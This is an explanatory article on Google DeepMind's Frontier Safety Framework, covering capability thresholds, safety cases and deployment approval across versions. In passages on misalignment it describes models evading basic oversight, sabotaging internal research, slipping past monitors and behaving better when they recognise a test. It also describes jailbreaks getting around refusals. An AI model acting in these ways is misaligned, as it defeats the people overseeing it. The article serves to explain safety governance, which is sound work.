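# Safety case reviews and deployment approval at Google DeepMind

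## What are critical capability levels and safety cases?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for detecting dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and deciding what safeguards those models need. Google DeepMind, the Google artificial intelligence laboratory that develops the Gemini models, first published the framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

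A model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) may be released outside Google only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, using a reviewable argument called a safety case. This rule dates from version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February 2025.

Other developers have similar documents. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter Frontier Risk, Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt one. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and capability thresholds are among the elements they share.

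### Which models and which risks

Google DeepMind uses "frontier model" to mean a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities whose reasoning and ability to act on its own are close to or better than those of Google's other models. The standard therefore rises as Google's models improve. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

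The framework covers four areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a model helps someone to develop, prepare or carry out an attack;
- cyber attack, where a model gives the same kind of help to an attacker;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a highly persuasive model in ways that could cause harm on a large scale;
- machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and misalignment, where a model's ability to do AI research, or its tendency to act against its developers' intentions, weakens society's ability to manage the risks of AI.

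The first three areas concern people misusing the model, while the fourth concerns harm that may come from the model itself or from AI progress too fast for anyone to govern. Google DeepMind calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Other risks fall under Google's other safety policies.

### How Google DeepMind derives a CCL

To derive a CCL, researchers first trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. This threat modelling involves working out who might attack, by what means, and where they would need help. The researchers then identify the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to play its part in one of those paths, and that set becomes the CCL. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the CBRN work for Gemini 3 Pro centred on scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers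 "meaningful uplift", meaning help that makes a real difference to what they can do.

In a biological attack, for example, an attacker roughly speaking has to obtain a dangerous agent, produce enough of it and release it, and most people who tried would get stuck at some stage. The threshold should sit at a model that reliably gets an unskilled person past the stages where attempts usually fail. A model that recites textbook biology gives an attacker little extra help, because textbooks already exist.

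The actual wording is more abstract. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. "Expected harm" usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a modest rise in the chance of a very large attack can be enough. Because the definition covers only actors with low to medium resources, help to a well-funded state weapons programme would not by itself bring a model to this level.

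The cyber threshold, "cyber uplift level 1", has no such restriction. A model reaches it by providing enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. The attacker could be anyone, including a skilled criminal group.

Neither definition sets a threshold for "severe", such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, and the framework's glossary doesn't define the word. Whether a model has reached a CCL is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

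The two CCLs for AI research work somewhat differently. A model reaches the lower one, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. Examining the model alone can't establish whether this has happened, so Google DeepMind allows itself to use information about its own pace of research. A model reaches the higher one, "ML R&D automation level 1", when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

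### Measuring how close a model is

Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical capability level. These evaluations test for dangerous capabilities and are based on the scenarios from the threat modelling. Testers try to give the model the tools, surrounding software and computing time that a real user might give it, because without them it can seem less capable than the systems people will build from it.

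For example, Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems hosted at MIT, the CBRN tests included question sets such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. Google DeepMind found that successive Gemini models had become more capable and that 2.5 Pro could produce detailed technical knowledge. But it also found that no Gemini model of the time "consistently or completely" got a user through the key bottleneck stages, so it concluded that 2.5 Pro had not crossed the CBRN threshold.

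A model might reach a CCL between one round of tests and the next, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly before each CCL. When a model crosses the threshold, the company examines more closely how near the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which will usually include stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. Crossing the threshold does not in itself call for a safety case. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises Google's disclosure that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attack but not the CCL.

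Tracked capability levels (TCLs), which Google DeepMind added in April 2026, do a different job. An alert threshold warns that severe harm may soon become possible; a TCL marks a capability that could already lead to a lesser harm, "significant" in the framework's vocabulary. Version 3.1 has two:

- The CBRN TCL has nearly the same wording as the CBRN CCL, with significant harm in place of severe harm.
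- The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL concerns models that can discover and use details of the setting in which they run, and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The company must carry out a residual risk assessment at either kind of level. This is a judgement of how much risk remains once the planned safeguards are in place. Only a CCL requires a safety case as well.

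By October 2026, Google had written in a safety report that it could not rule out its new model, without mitigations, "approaching" the first cyber CCL, the first CBRN CCL (for biological information) and the stealth TCL. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model has reached those levels.

### Security mitigations and deployment mitigations

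Google DeepMind sorts its safeguards into two groups by what they protect against. Security mitigations prevent people from stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that anyone who holds the weights can remove most of the safeguards. They can then run the model outside the company's control.

The framework recommends a security level for each CCL, using a scale it adapts from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level "2+" for the three misuse CCLs, level 3 for the acceleration CCL and level 4 for the automation CCL. Level 2+ may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and mock attacks by testers acting as well-resourced intruders. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind reserves the right to decide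 that a different level is adequate.

Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use. For misuse, they include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users' requests, verifying their identities, suspending accounts, and patching "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around refusals. For the risks of AI research and misalignment, they also include limits on what the model can do, audits of its behaviour, and further training to keep it behaving as its developers intend. Some of these mitigations also apply inside Google, because a model could do serious damage there while automating research or building security systems.

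Google DeepMind (2025) said in its September announcement of version 3.0 that it applies both kinds of mitigation before a model reaches a CCL, as part of ordinary model development. Once a model reaches a CCL, the company must also justify deployment with a safety case.

### What a safety case is

Safety cases come from safety engineering, and industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used them long before AI developers did. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, uses the same definition.

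A hospital infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In 2010 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers of these pumps for safety cases. The example below is a much simplified safety case for an imaginary pump.

The claim is that the pump will not give a patient a dangerous overdose. The argument starts from the ways an overdose could happen. A nurse may type in the wrong rate, the motor may run too fast, or the drug may flow freely under gravity after someone pulls the tube out of the machine. The manufacturer has built a safeguard against each of these. Software rejects excessive rates, a sensor stops the motor, and a clamp closes when the tube comes out. If the list of causes is complete and the safeguards work, the claim follows.

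The evidence consists of the hazard analysis behind that list and the test results for each safeguard, including, say, 300 trials in which the clamp closed every time. The case also rests on assumptions, for example that the hospital pharmacy keeps the software's drug limits up to date and that a nurse will answer an alarm within a few minutes. It also states the conditions of use, which are adult patients, certain drugs and a staffed ward. If a patient took the same pump home, the test results would still be valid, but the safety case would no longer hold because nobody would be there to answer the alarm.

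Engineers often call this pattern claim, argument, evidence. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, includes a worked example. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses slightly different names for the parts of an AI safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The safety case has to explain why 300 successes are enough, whereas a test report would contain only the clamp result. If the trials were independent and resembled real use, 300 successes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the clamp fails less than about 1% of the time. In a hospital where staff pull out the tube a thousand times a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean ten uncontrolled flows of drug a year. Auld (2013), in a presentation on safety cases in British defence, quotes a version of the defence standard that explicitly requires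 the argument to demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe.

A checklist would cover whether the pump has an alarm, a clamp and a rate limit, but a pump could pass every item without anyone examining a danger that wasn't on the list. Industry once relied heavily on this approach. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) recounts that designers and operators claimed safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements, until accidents such as the Windscale nuclear fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster prompted a rethink. According to Kelly, they had lacked a systematic consideration of safety and a way of communicating it to the regulator.

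Inspectors can verify checklists quickly, and checklists work well where long experience has shown what goes wrong, but there is no such experience with frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore presents flexibility as an advantage, because developers can choose the methods that best suit a particular system. It adds that having to spell out the argument helps developers and outsiders find its weak points. But the developer also chooses which claims to make and which evidence to present, so a great deal depends on how rigorously reviewers challenge the case.

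A safety case also differs from the document people usually read, which is the safety case report. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes the case as bringing together all the safety information on a project, and the report as summarising its arguments. Someone who has only the report can follow the reasoning but may be unable to check the information behind it.

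Google DeepMind uses the term more narrowly than the defence standard does, to mean an "assessable argument" that the severe risks tied to a model's CCLs have been reduced to an acceptable level. For a model at the biological threshold, the claim would be about the extra risk of a severe attack, and the evidence might include how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The conditions of use would matter as much as they do for the pump, since an argument that holds for a few dozen known testers may fail for a public release.

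## What steps must a model pass before release?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the current procedure. On 23 September 2026, Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026) that Google DeepMind listed no later version.

Google first tests what a model can do. If the model is dangerous enough, staff build safeguards and estimate the remaining risk, and an internal governance body decides whether it is acceptable. If the model has reached neither a critical capability level (CCL) nor a tracked capability level (TCL), the company treats the risk as acceptable and the framework calls for no further review before release.

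### Testing what the model can do

The company conducts a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. Testers work out how close the model is to each CCL and TCL, ignoring its safeguards. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights could give someone access to it.

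Most of the evidence comes from the early warning evaluations. Google DeepMind may add results from outside evaluators, information that doesn't depend on the particular model, and lessons from incidents with models already in use. The framework has no formula for combining this evidence, so staff have to judge whether the model has reached a level.

That judgement affects how much review a model needs. If two models have nearly the same hacking ability, but testers place one just below the cyber CCL and the other just above it, only the one above needs a safety case. The one below doesn't need a residual risk assessment either, because there is no TCL for cyber attack. The difference is smaller for CBRN weapons, because a model just short of the CCL would probably have reached the TCL already, and the governance body would still have to accept the remaining risk.

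### When a new version needs a fresh assessment

Developers keep training a model after its first release, and Google may publish several versions from the same original training run. Google DeepMind does a quicker check on these versions, called a material capability change assessment, after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills). Staff look at the version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that it is still below the thresholds.

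A full assessment follows only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Suppose Google releases a model that is far below every threshold, then trains an update that is much better at translation. The reasons for thinking the model safe haven't changed, so Google doesn't need to do a full assessment. Now suppose the original model was close to the cyber CCL and the update solves twice as many hacking exercises. The old reasons may no longer hold, so Google has to assess the model again.

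Staff compare each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, which may be several releases back. This matters when a model improves gradually. If five updates in a row each score 4% higher than the one before, no single step looks large, but the fifth scores about 22% higher than the last fully assessed version.

Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, training data, better algorithms and computing power in one number, and a sixfold increase roughly means a model two to two and a half times as large. In Version 2.0, the company dropped this schedule and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

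Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) called for another risk assessment when a model had new capabilities or a material increase in performance, although staff could skip any step where the earlier work was still appropriate. Version 3.1 added the second condition, that the change must also undermine the earlier assessment's reasoning. This saves work on models far from a threshold, but it also means that staff decide whether an improvement is dangerous before doing the full testing needed to find out.

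### The exception for low-risk releases

A footnote in version 3.1 lets Google DeepMind skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk external deployments. These are small, private releases to particular groups or organisations, such as a few trusted testers. The governance body must first decide that the release's remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL.

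Suppose Google wants 20 security researchers at partner companies to try an early model before testing is finished. The reviewers assume the model could give serious help with cyber attacks. They then consider whether it would still be acceptable to give it to these 20 people, since Google knows who they are and can log their use. If so, the researchers can start, and they may find things that Google's own staff would miss.

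Under the exception, a model does not have to be tested but still needs approval. It is less clear whether the reviewers need a safety case. The footnote calls for one "where a CCL has been reached", but without an assessment the company may not know whether the model has reached one. The wording allows two readings. On the strict reading, reviewers who assume the worst also need a safety case written on that assumption. On the looser reading, they need one only if the company already has reason to think the model is at a CCL, perhaps because an earlier version was.

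The framework doesn't set a numerical threshold for how small a launch must be to count as low-risk. A restricted launch is still an external deployment, whatever its size. One restricted launch was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google at first withheld from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### From alert threshold to response plan

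Alert thresholds apply only to CCLs, not TCLs. Google DeepMind originally intended a model to reach the threshold before it was within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. Version 3.1 does not specify this margin, but the company may test more often or move the threshold if models improve faster than expected.

Google DeepMind describes the response plan that follows an alert as preparation for future models that reach the critical capability level (CCL). The company can therefore release a model that has crossed only the alert threshold while staff are still carrying out the plan.

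In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) also required governance bodies to review and approve the response plan. Version 3.1 does not state this requirement, and the approval it describes comes later, just before deployment.

### Building safeguards and getting approval

Once a model reaches a CCL or TCL, staff repeatedly develop and test safeguards. They might train the model to refuse a class of dangerous requests, have a red team (testers acting as attackers) try to get around the refusals, fix what failed, and test again. Meanwhile, they prepare the residual risk assessment and, if the model has reached a CCL, supplement it with a safety case.

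The deployment can then go ahead only if the governance body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind bases this decision on the harm that might come from "the proposed external deployment", so an approval to supply 200 business customers would not seem to cover a later launch to the public. After release, new information may lead the company to update the safety case and send it back for review.

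A separate security condition covers further development as well as deployment, because someone could steal a model before its release. Google may accept less than the recommended level of protection for the weights, for example because that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models.

The deployment safeguards against misuse apply only when people outside Google will use the model. An employee could in principle also use it to plan an attack, but Google DeepMind thinks existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, address that risk, and it requires nothing further for now.

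### Four invented models

Suppose a model solves enough hacking exercises to cross the alert threshold for cyber attack, but experts conclude that it is still short of the CCL, and it has reached no TCL. Google must draw up a response plan, but doesn't need a safety case before deploying the model inside or outside the company.

If a model has reached the CBRN tracked capability level (TCL), Google must prepare a residual risk assessment, and the governance body must accept it before any external deployment. No safety case is necessary. Employees can use the model without this process.

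There is still no safety case for a model that has reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, but Google DeepMind requires approval before high-risk internal deployments as well as external ones, and it repeats the residual risk assessment periodically. If the risk from internal use is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

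**A model at a misuse CCL.** Suppose the model has reached the CBRN CCL, and Google wants to use it in three ways:

- Its own engineers want help with ordinary programming. This doesn't require a safety case, though the weights need adequate security.
- Forty outside scientists want to test it. This is an external deployment, so the governance body must first accept the residual risk, including a safety case. The argument can rely on the fact that there are only forty users and that Google knows who they are.
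- The product team wants to offer it to the public. This needs a safety case too, and the one written for the forty scientists won't be enough, because anyone could now sign up.

A model that reaches the automation CCL for AI research may need a safety case even if Google plans to use it only internally. Researchers who want it to run experiments for the next Gemini model need an approved safety case first, because Google lists automating AI research as an example of a high-risk internal deployment. Using the same model to tidy up meeting notes, or training it further, would probably not count as high-risk and would need no safety case.

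The acceleration CCL is harder to apply in advance. Its definition requires that the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so Google must already have been using the model in its research by the time the model reaches the CCL. A safety case can govern whether that use continues or spreads, but it can't come before the use that led to the CCL. Any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

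Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) avoided this problem. Its corresponding level covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so a finding that the model could do this was enough to meet the definition. Version 3.0 removed "can" from the definition.

### How the safety case rule changed

| Version | When a safety case is needed | Deployments it covers | Role of the safety case | Putting work on hold |
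|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No fixed trigger; it belongs to one of four illustrative mitigation levels | Deployment in general | Basis for a target that safeguards must meet | The company "would" pause deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | At every misuse CCL, which then included AI research | General availability | The assessment of the safeguards takes this form | The response plan "may" include a pause |
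| 3.0 (September 2025) | At every misuse or AI research CCL | All external deployments, plus large-scale internal ones for AI research CCLs | The assessment of the safeguards takes this form | No mention |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | At every misuse or AI research CCL | All external deployments, plus high-risk internal ones for AI research CCLs | Supplement to the residual risk assessment | No mention |

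#### Version 1.0: one option among four

The first version had four levels of deployment mitigation. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filtering. Level 1 added safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic attacks by a red team. Level 2 was called "safety case with red team validation". Level 3 meant preventing access to the capability altogether, which Google DeepMind described as an open research problem.

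At level 2, the safety case helped set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and Google DeepMind could deploy the model only after the safeguards met it. The target was meant to keep the number of incidents below a preset limit. For example, if the company expected 10,000 attempts a year to get dangerous biological instructions from a model and decided it could tolerate at most ten successes, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of the attempts. The red team would test whether they did.

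Level 2 also included some protection against misuse inside Google, such as automatic monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. But the company hadn't yet decided which CCLs required which level, so readers couldn't tell from version 1.0 whether a particular model would need a safety case.

#### Version 2.0: a requirement before general availability

In February 2025 Google DeepMind made level 2 the standard process for every misuse CCL. It said the process was worth applying to all CCLs and extended naturally to the risks level 3 had been meant for. From then on, any model found to have reached a misuse CCL had to go through the process.

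The role of the safety case also changed from version 1.0, where it was a basis for setting a target. Staff now assessed the safeguards in a safety case, which a corporate governance body had to find adequate for each CCL the model had reached.

The requirement applied before "general availability", which meant a public deployment intended for production use without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. Google could therefore have given a model at the CBRN CCL to several thousand invited users without a safety case. A public preview that the company called experimental might also have fallen outside the definition, since it wasn't intended for production use. Internal use didn't require a safety case, and the new process no longer included the monitoring of internal deployments at the old level 2.

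Version 2.0 also separately addressed models that might deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind recommended that developers write a safety case for this risk, arguing either that the model was below the relevant CCL and so couldn't substantially undermine control, or that automated monitoring would catch it if it tried. The first argument would have meant writing a safety case for a model that had not reached the threshold, whereas misuse required one only when a model had reached it. The company said it expected to develop the approach, but version 3.0 no longer included it.

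Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that clause but still include the statement that the measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them.

#### Version 3.0: all external releases and some internal ones

From September 2025, a model that had reached a CCL needed an approved safety case before any external deployment. Under this rule, the invited users in the earlier example would have had to wait for a review. Google DeepMind noted that a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one, so a safety case for a few testers could be easier to make.

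Version 3.0 also moved AI research out of the misuse category and required a safety case before large-scale internal deployments of models at an AI research CCL. Thousands of copies of such a model doing research inside the company may affect AI progress as much as if outsiders were using them. Under version 2.0, Google could have run those copies without a safety case as long as it used the model only internally.

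The same revision changed the definitions of the CCLs, which affected how often the requirement would apply. In version 2.0, a model reached the cyber uplift CCL if it significantly assisted with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 replaced this cost threshold with a test of whether the help led to additional expected harm at severe scale. An evaluator must now judge whether cheaper attacks would lead to more attacks or worse ones, and might decide that they wouldn't if defenders were improving just as fast.

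Version 3.0 widened the definition for CBRN weapons in one respect, from help to a "low-resourced actor" in version 2.0 to help to actors with low to medium resources. For AI research, version 3.0 dropped the example of progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 and refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

#### Version 3.1: the safety case as a supplement

In version 3.0, the governance body had to decide whether the safety case was adequate. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind asks it to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, based partly on the safety case.

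The two decisions will usually be the same, but they can differ. Suppose the reviewers believe a release is safe, mainly because a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, but find the safety case badly argued. Under version 3.0, they would have had to reject the case as inadequate or ask for a better one. Under version 3.1, they would still need a safety case, but they could more easily conclude from all the evidence that the risk was acceptable.

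The new arrangement also lets Google DeepMind review less dangerous models, because a residual risk assessment no longer requires a safety case. Under version 3.0, a model that could contribute to significant but not severe CBRN harm needed neither.

For internal use, version 3.1 replaced "large scale", which version 3.0 did not define, with "high-risk". It defines high-risk deployments by what employees do with the model, including any use that could enable a severe threat. If ten engineers used a model at an AI research CCL to rebuild the system that controls access to Google's data centres, the deployment would probably have been too small for version 3.0, but version 3.1 covers it. Version 3.1 might not cover 50,000 employees using the same model to summarise documents, even though that deployment is large by most standards.

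### Putting development or deployment on hold

Version 1.0 addressed the possibility that a model might trigger the warning before suitable safeguards were ready. In that case, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or would introduce additional protocols, which could be as modest as a more precise set of tests. Either response was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security and that no model at a CCL went into use without appropriate deployment safeguards.

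Version 2.0 weakened the wording. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate ones were ready. This left the company free to choose a response other than a pause.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention pausing work, but this makes little practical difference to the release of a model at a CCL, because the model can't be released until the governance body approves it. METR (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment plans as a common element of such policies, and describes them as commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. The approval rule has that effect for new deployments.

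The difference is greater for development. Suppose a model reaches the CBRN CCL halfway through training, and the weights don't have the recommended security. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind would have had to pause or take some other step to prevent this situation. Under version 3.1, the company can continue training if it judges the existing security adequate. If it judges the security inadequate, the model fails the test for an acceptable level of risk in "further development", but the framework doesn't specify whether training must stop.

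## What does the safety case have to show?

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one test for whether a model's deployment safeguards are adequate. For the critical capability levels (CCLs) and tracked capability levels (TCLs) the model has reached, the evidence must suggest that "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" has fallen to an acceptable level. When the model has reached a CCL, the safety case is the argument that the safeguards meet this test. For AI research and misalignment, the test also covers high-risk use inside Google.

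Reviewers assess how much deploying the model would increase risk, compared with not deploying it. Some people will attempt cyber attacks whatever Google releases, and those attacks don't count against the model.

"Likelihood" is narrower than the "expected harm" in the CCL definitions, which also covers the size of the harm. If a model doesn't lead to any more cyber attacks but lets each attacker shut down ten hospitals instead of one, the likelihood of an attack stays the same while the expected harm rises tenfold. A safety case that counted only the number of attacks would arguably meet the literal wording, though Google DeepMind probably doesn't mean to ignore such a model, because it lists the consequences of misuse among the things an assessment can consider. The wording was less of a problem in version 3.0, which referred to the likelihood of "severe harm", since an attack on ten hospitals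 might be severe where an attack on one is not. Google DeepMind dropped "severe" when it extended the test to TCLs.

### How the wording has changed

Google DeepMind has described the aim of a safety case in several ways since February 2025.

| Version | Risk level in the framework's definition | Risk level in the announcement | Test for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "minimised to an appropriate level" | "minimised to an acceptable level" | The safety case is "adequate" |
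| 3.0 (September 2025) | "reduced to an appropriate level" | "reduced to manageable levels" | The increase in likelihood of severe harm is acceptable |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "reduced to an acceptable level" | No press release | The increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment is acceptable |

These changes in wording probably don't alter the test. "Minimised" would be the strictest of these words on its own, because it means making the risk as small as possible, but "to an appropriate level" removes most of that strictness. Google DeepMind (2025) also used "acceptable" in its February announcement where the framework published the same day used "appropriate", which suggests that the company treats the two words as interchangeable.

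Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required the governance body to find the safety case adequate, but didn't explain what would make it adequate. Version 3.0 explains that adequacy depends on the increase in the likelihood of harm.

Version 3.0 also introduced its conditions for accepting a model's risk with "if, for example", which made them only examples of how a model might qualify. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the list reads as actual conditions.

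The third edit changes how Google DeepMind judges safeguards. In version 3.0, it looked at how much they had reduced the risk, for example whether the risk was "substantially lower" than it would be from the same model without them. But a large reduction can still leave a large risk. If an unprotected model would lead to 200 extra attacks a year and its safeguards prevent 90% of them, 20 attacks remain. In version 3.1, the corresponding example is whether attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all, which shifts the focus to the remaining risk.

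### Evidence about misuse

For misuse, Google DeepMind lists five factors that a residual risk assessment "could take into account". It doesn't weight them, and staff may leave some out or add others. The glossary is just as flexible about what a safety case may be based on.

A safety case first has to show that the safeguards are effective. Google DeepMind's example combines the refusal rate with robustness to jailbreaks, because neither figure means much alone. A model might refuse 99% of plainly worded dangerous requests, but a determined attacker will also try jailbreaks. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 30% chance of working, five attempts give the attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly has separate chapters on the coverage of the misuse safeguards and on their robustness to adversaries.

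The safety case also covers several things that could go wrong: misuse, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the failure of safeguards because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them. For example, a user might circumvent a safeguard with a jailbreak, or an engineer might deactivate a filter by mistake. Capability can improve without any change to the model, for instance when outsiders build software that lets it work on a problem for days and retry whatever fails. A safety case that holds only for the model as tested, with the tools available at the time, may therefore soon be out of date.

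A wider deployment reaches more potential attackers, and Google knows less about them. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to do serious harm. A group of 40 outside testers would have about a 0.4% chance of including one, and Google can check who the testers are. Among 100 million users there would be about 10,000, and safeguards that stopped 99.9% of them would still let ten through. The safety case for a small deployment can therefore rely on weaker technical safeguards.

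Another factor is what other public models can already do and how well their developers protect them. It raises harder questions than the other factors, and there is a worked example later in this section.

Finally, staff can look at past incidents. The more often people try to misuse models at the level in question, the stronger the safeguards have to be. This is reasonable for ordinary hacking, which leaves plenty of data, but past incidents are much less informative about mass-casualty attacks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little history to go on. Attempts may also have been rare only because earlier models weren't much use to attackers, in which case the record is a poor guide to the risk from a more useful model.

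### Evidence about AI research and misalignment

The list for AI research and misalignment also includes effectiveness, failure of safeguards and scope, but it counts the model among the potential adversaries. Tests might show, for instance, that neither outside attackers nor "the model in question" could easily get around the safeguards. According to the glossary, a safety case may cover how effective mitigations are relative to the model's capabilities. For example, a monitor that reliably catches a weak model's attempts at sabotage may miss those of a stronger one.

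A safety case can consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do if it tries). A person who uses a model to plan an attack supplies the intention, so the model's tendencies matter mainly because they affect whether it refuses. If the danger is that a model will tamper with experiments it runs inside Google, the risk depends heavily on whether it has any tendency to do so. Google DeepMind says that data on propensity and past incidents could justify stronger or weaker safeguards.

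Such data are hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Zvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models were, and finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. A safety case that relied on good behaviour in tests would need some reason to think the model would behave as well in ordinary use, while one that relied on monitoring and restricted access would depend less on that assumption.

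This list omits the comparison with other public models. Google DeepMind doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the comparison is less relevant to sabotage than to misuse. An attacker whom Gemini refuses to help may use a competitor's model instead, so the refusal might prevent little harm. But if a model sabotages Google's own research, no competitor's model would have done that damage in its place. The comparison would make more sense for the pace of AI progress, since a company could argue that its rivals are accelerating research anyway. Omitting the factor avoids inviting that argument, but the list is open-ended and doesn't rule it out.

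Other developers' models do still matter to the security condition, for AI research CCLs as well as misuse CCLs.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

For misuse, Google DeepMind reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Marginal risk is the extra risk from one more release, given what is already available.

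Suppose 1,000 people will each attempt a certain kind of cyber attack next year. Without help from any AI model, 1% would succeed, or 10. With Google's new model and no safeguards, 3% would succeed, or 30. If Google's safeguards stop 900 of the people from using the model, 1% of those 900 would still succeed, or 9, and 3% of the other 100 would succeed, or 3. The total is 12 successful attacks, 2 more than without the release.

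Now suppose another company has already released a model with weaker safeguards, and 2.5% of the 1,000 attackers succeed with its help. There are then 25 successful attacks before Google releases anything. After Google's release, the 900 attackers without access to Google's model still have the rival's and carry out 22.5 successful attacks on average. The 100 with access to Google's model carry out 3. The total is 25.5, so Google's release adds only 0.5.

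| | No rival model | Rival model already public |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without Google's model | 10 | 25 |
| Successful attacks with Google's protected model | 12 | 25.5 |
| Increase from Google's release | 2 | 0.5 |

Google's model and safeguards are the same in both columns. If the reviewers would accept one extra attack, they would reject the model in the first column and approve it in the second, even though the second has more than twice as many successful attacks.

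The safeguards could also be weaker if the rival's model were already public. To keep the increase to one attack, Google would then have to stop 80% of the attackers, rather than the 95% it would have to stop if there were no rival.

In Google DeepMind's own example of the comparison, the other model must come from a company other than Google, be publicly deployed, have reached the same capability level and have less effective safeguards. Under these conditions, Google couldn't cite its own previous release as a reason for the next one, nor could it rely on a rumour that a competitor is about to launch something dangerous. But the conditions appear in an example of how to apply the factor, so it isn't clear that every one is binding.

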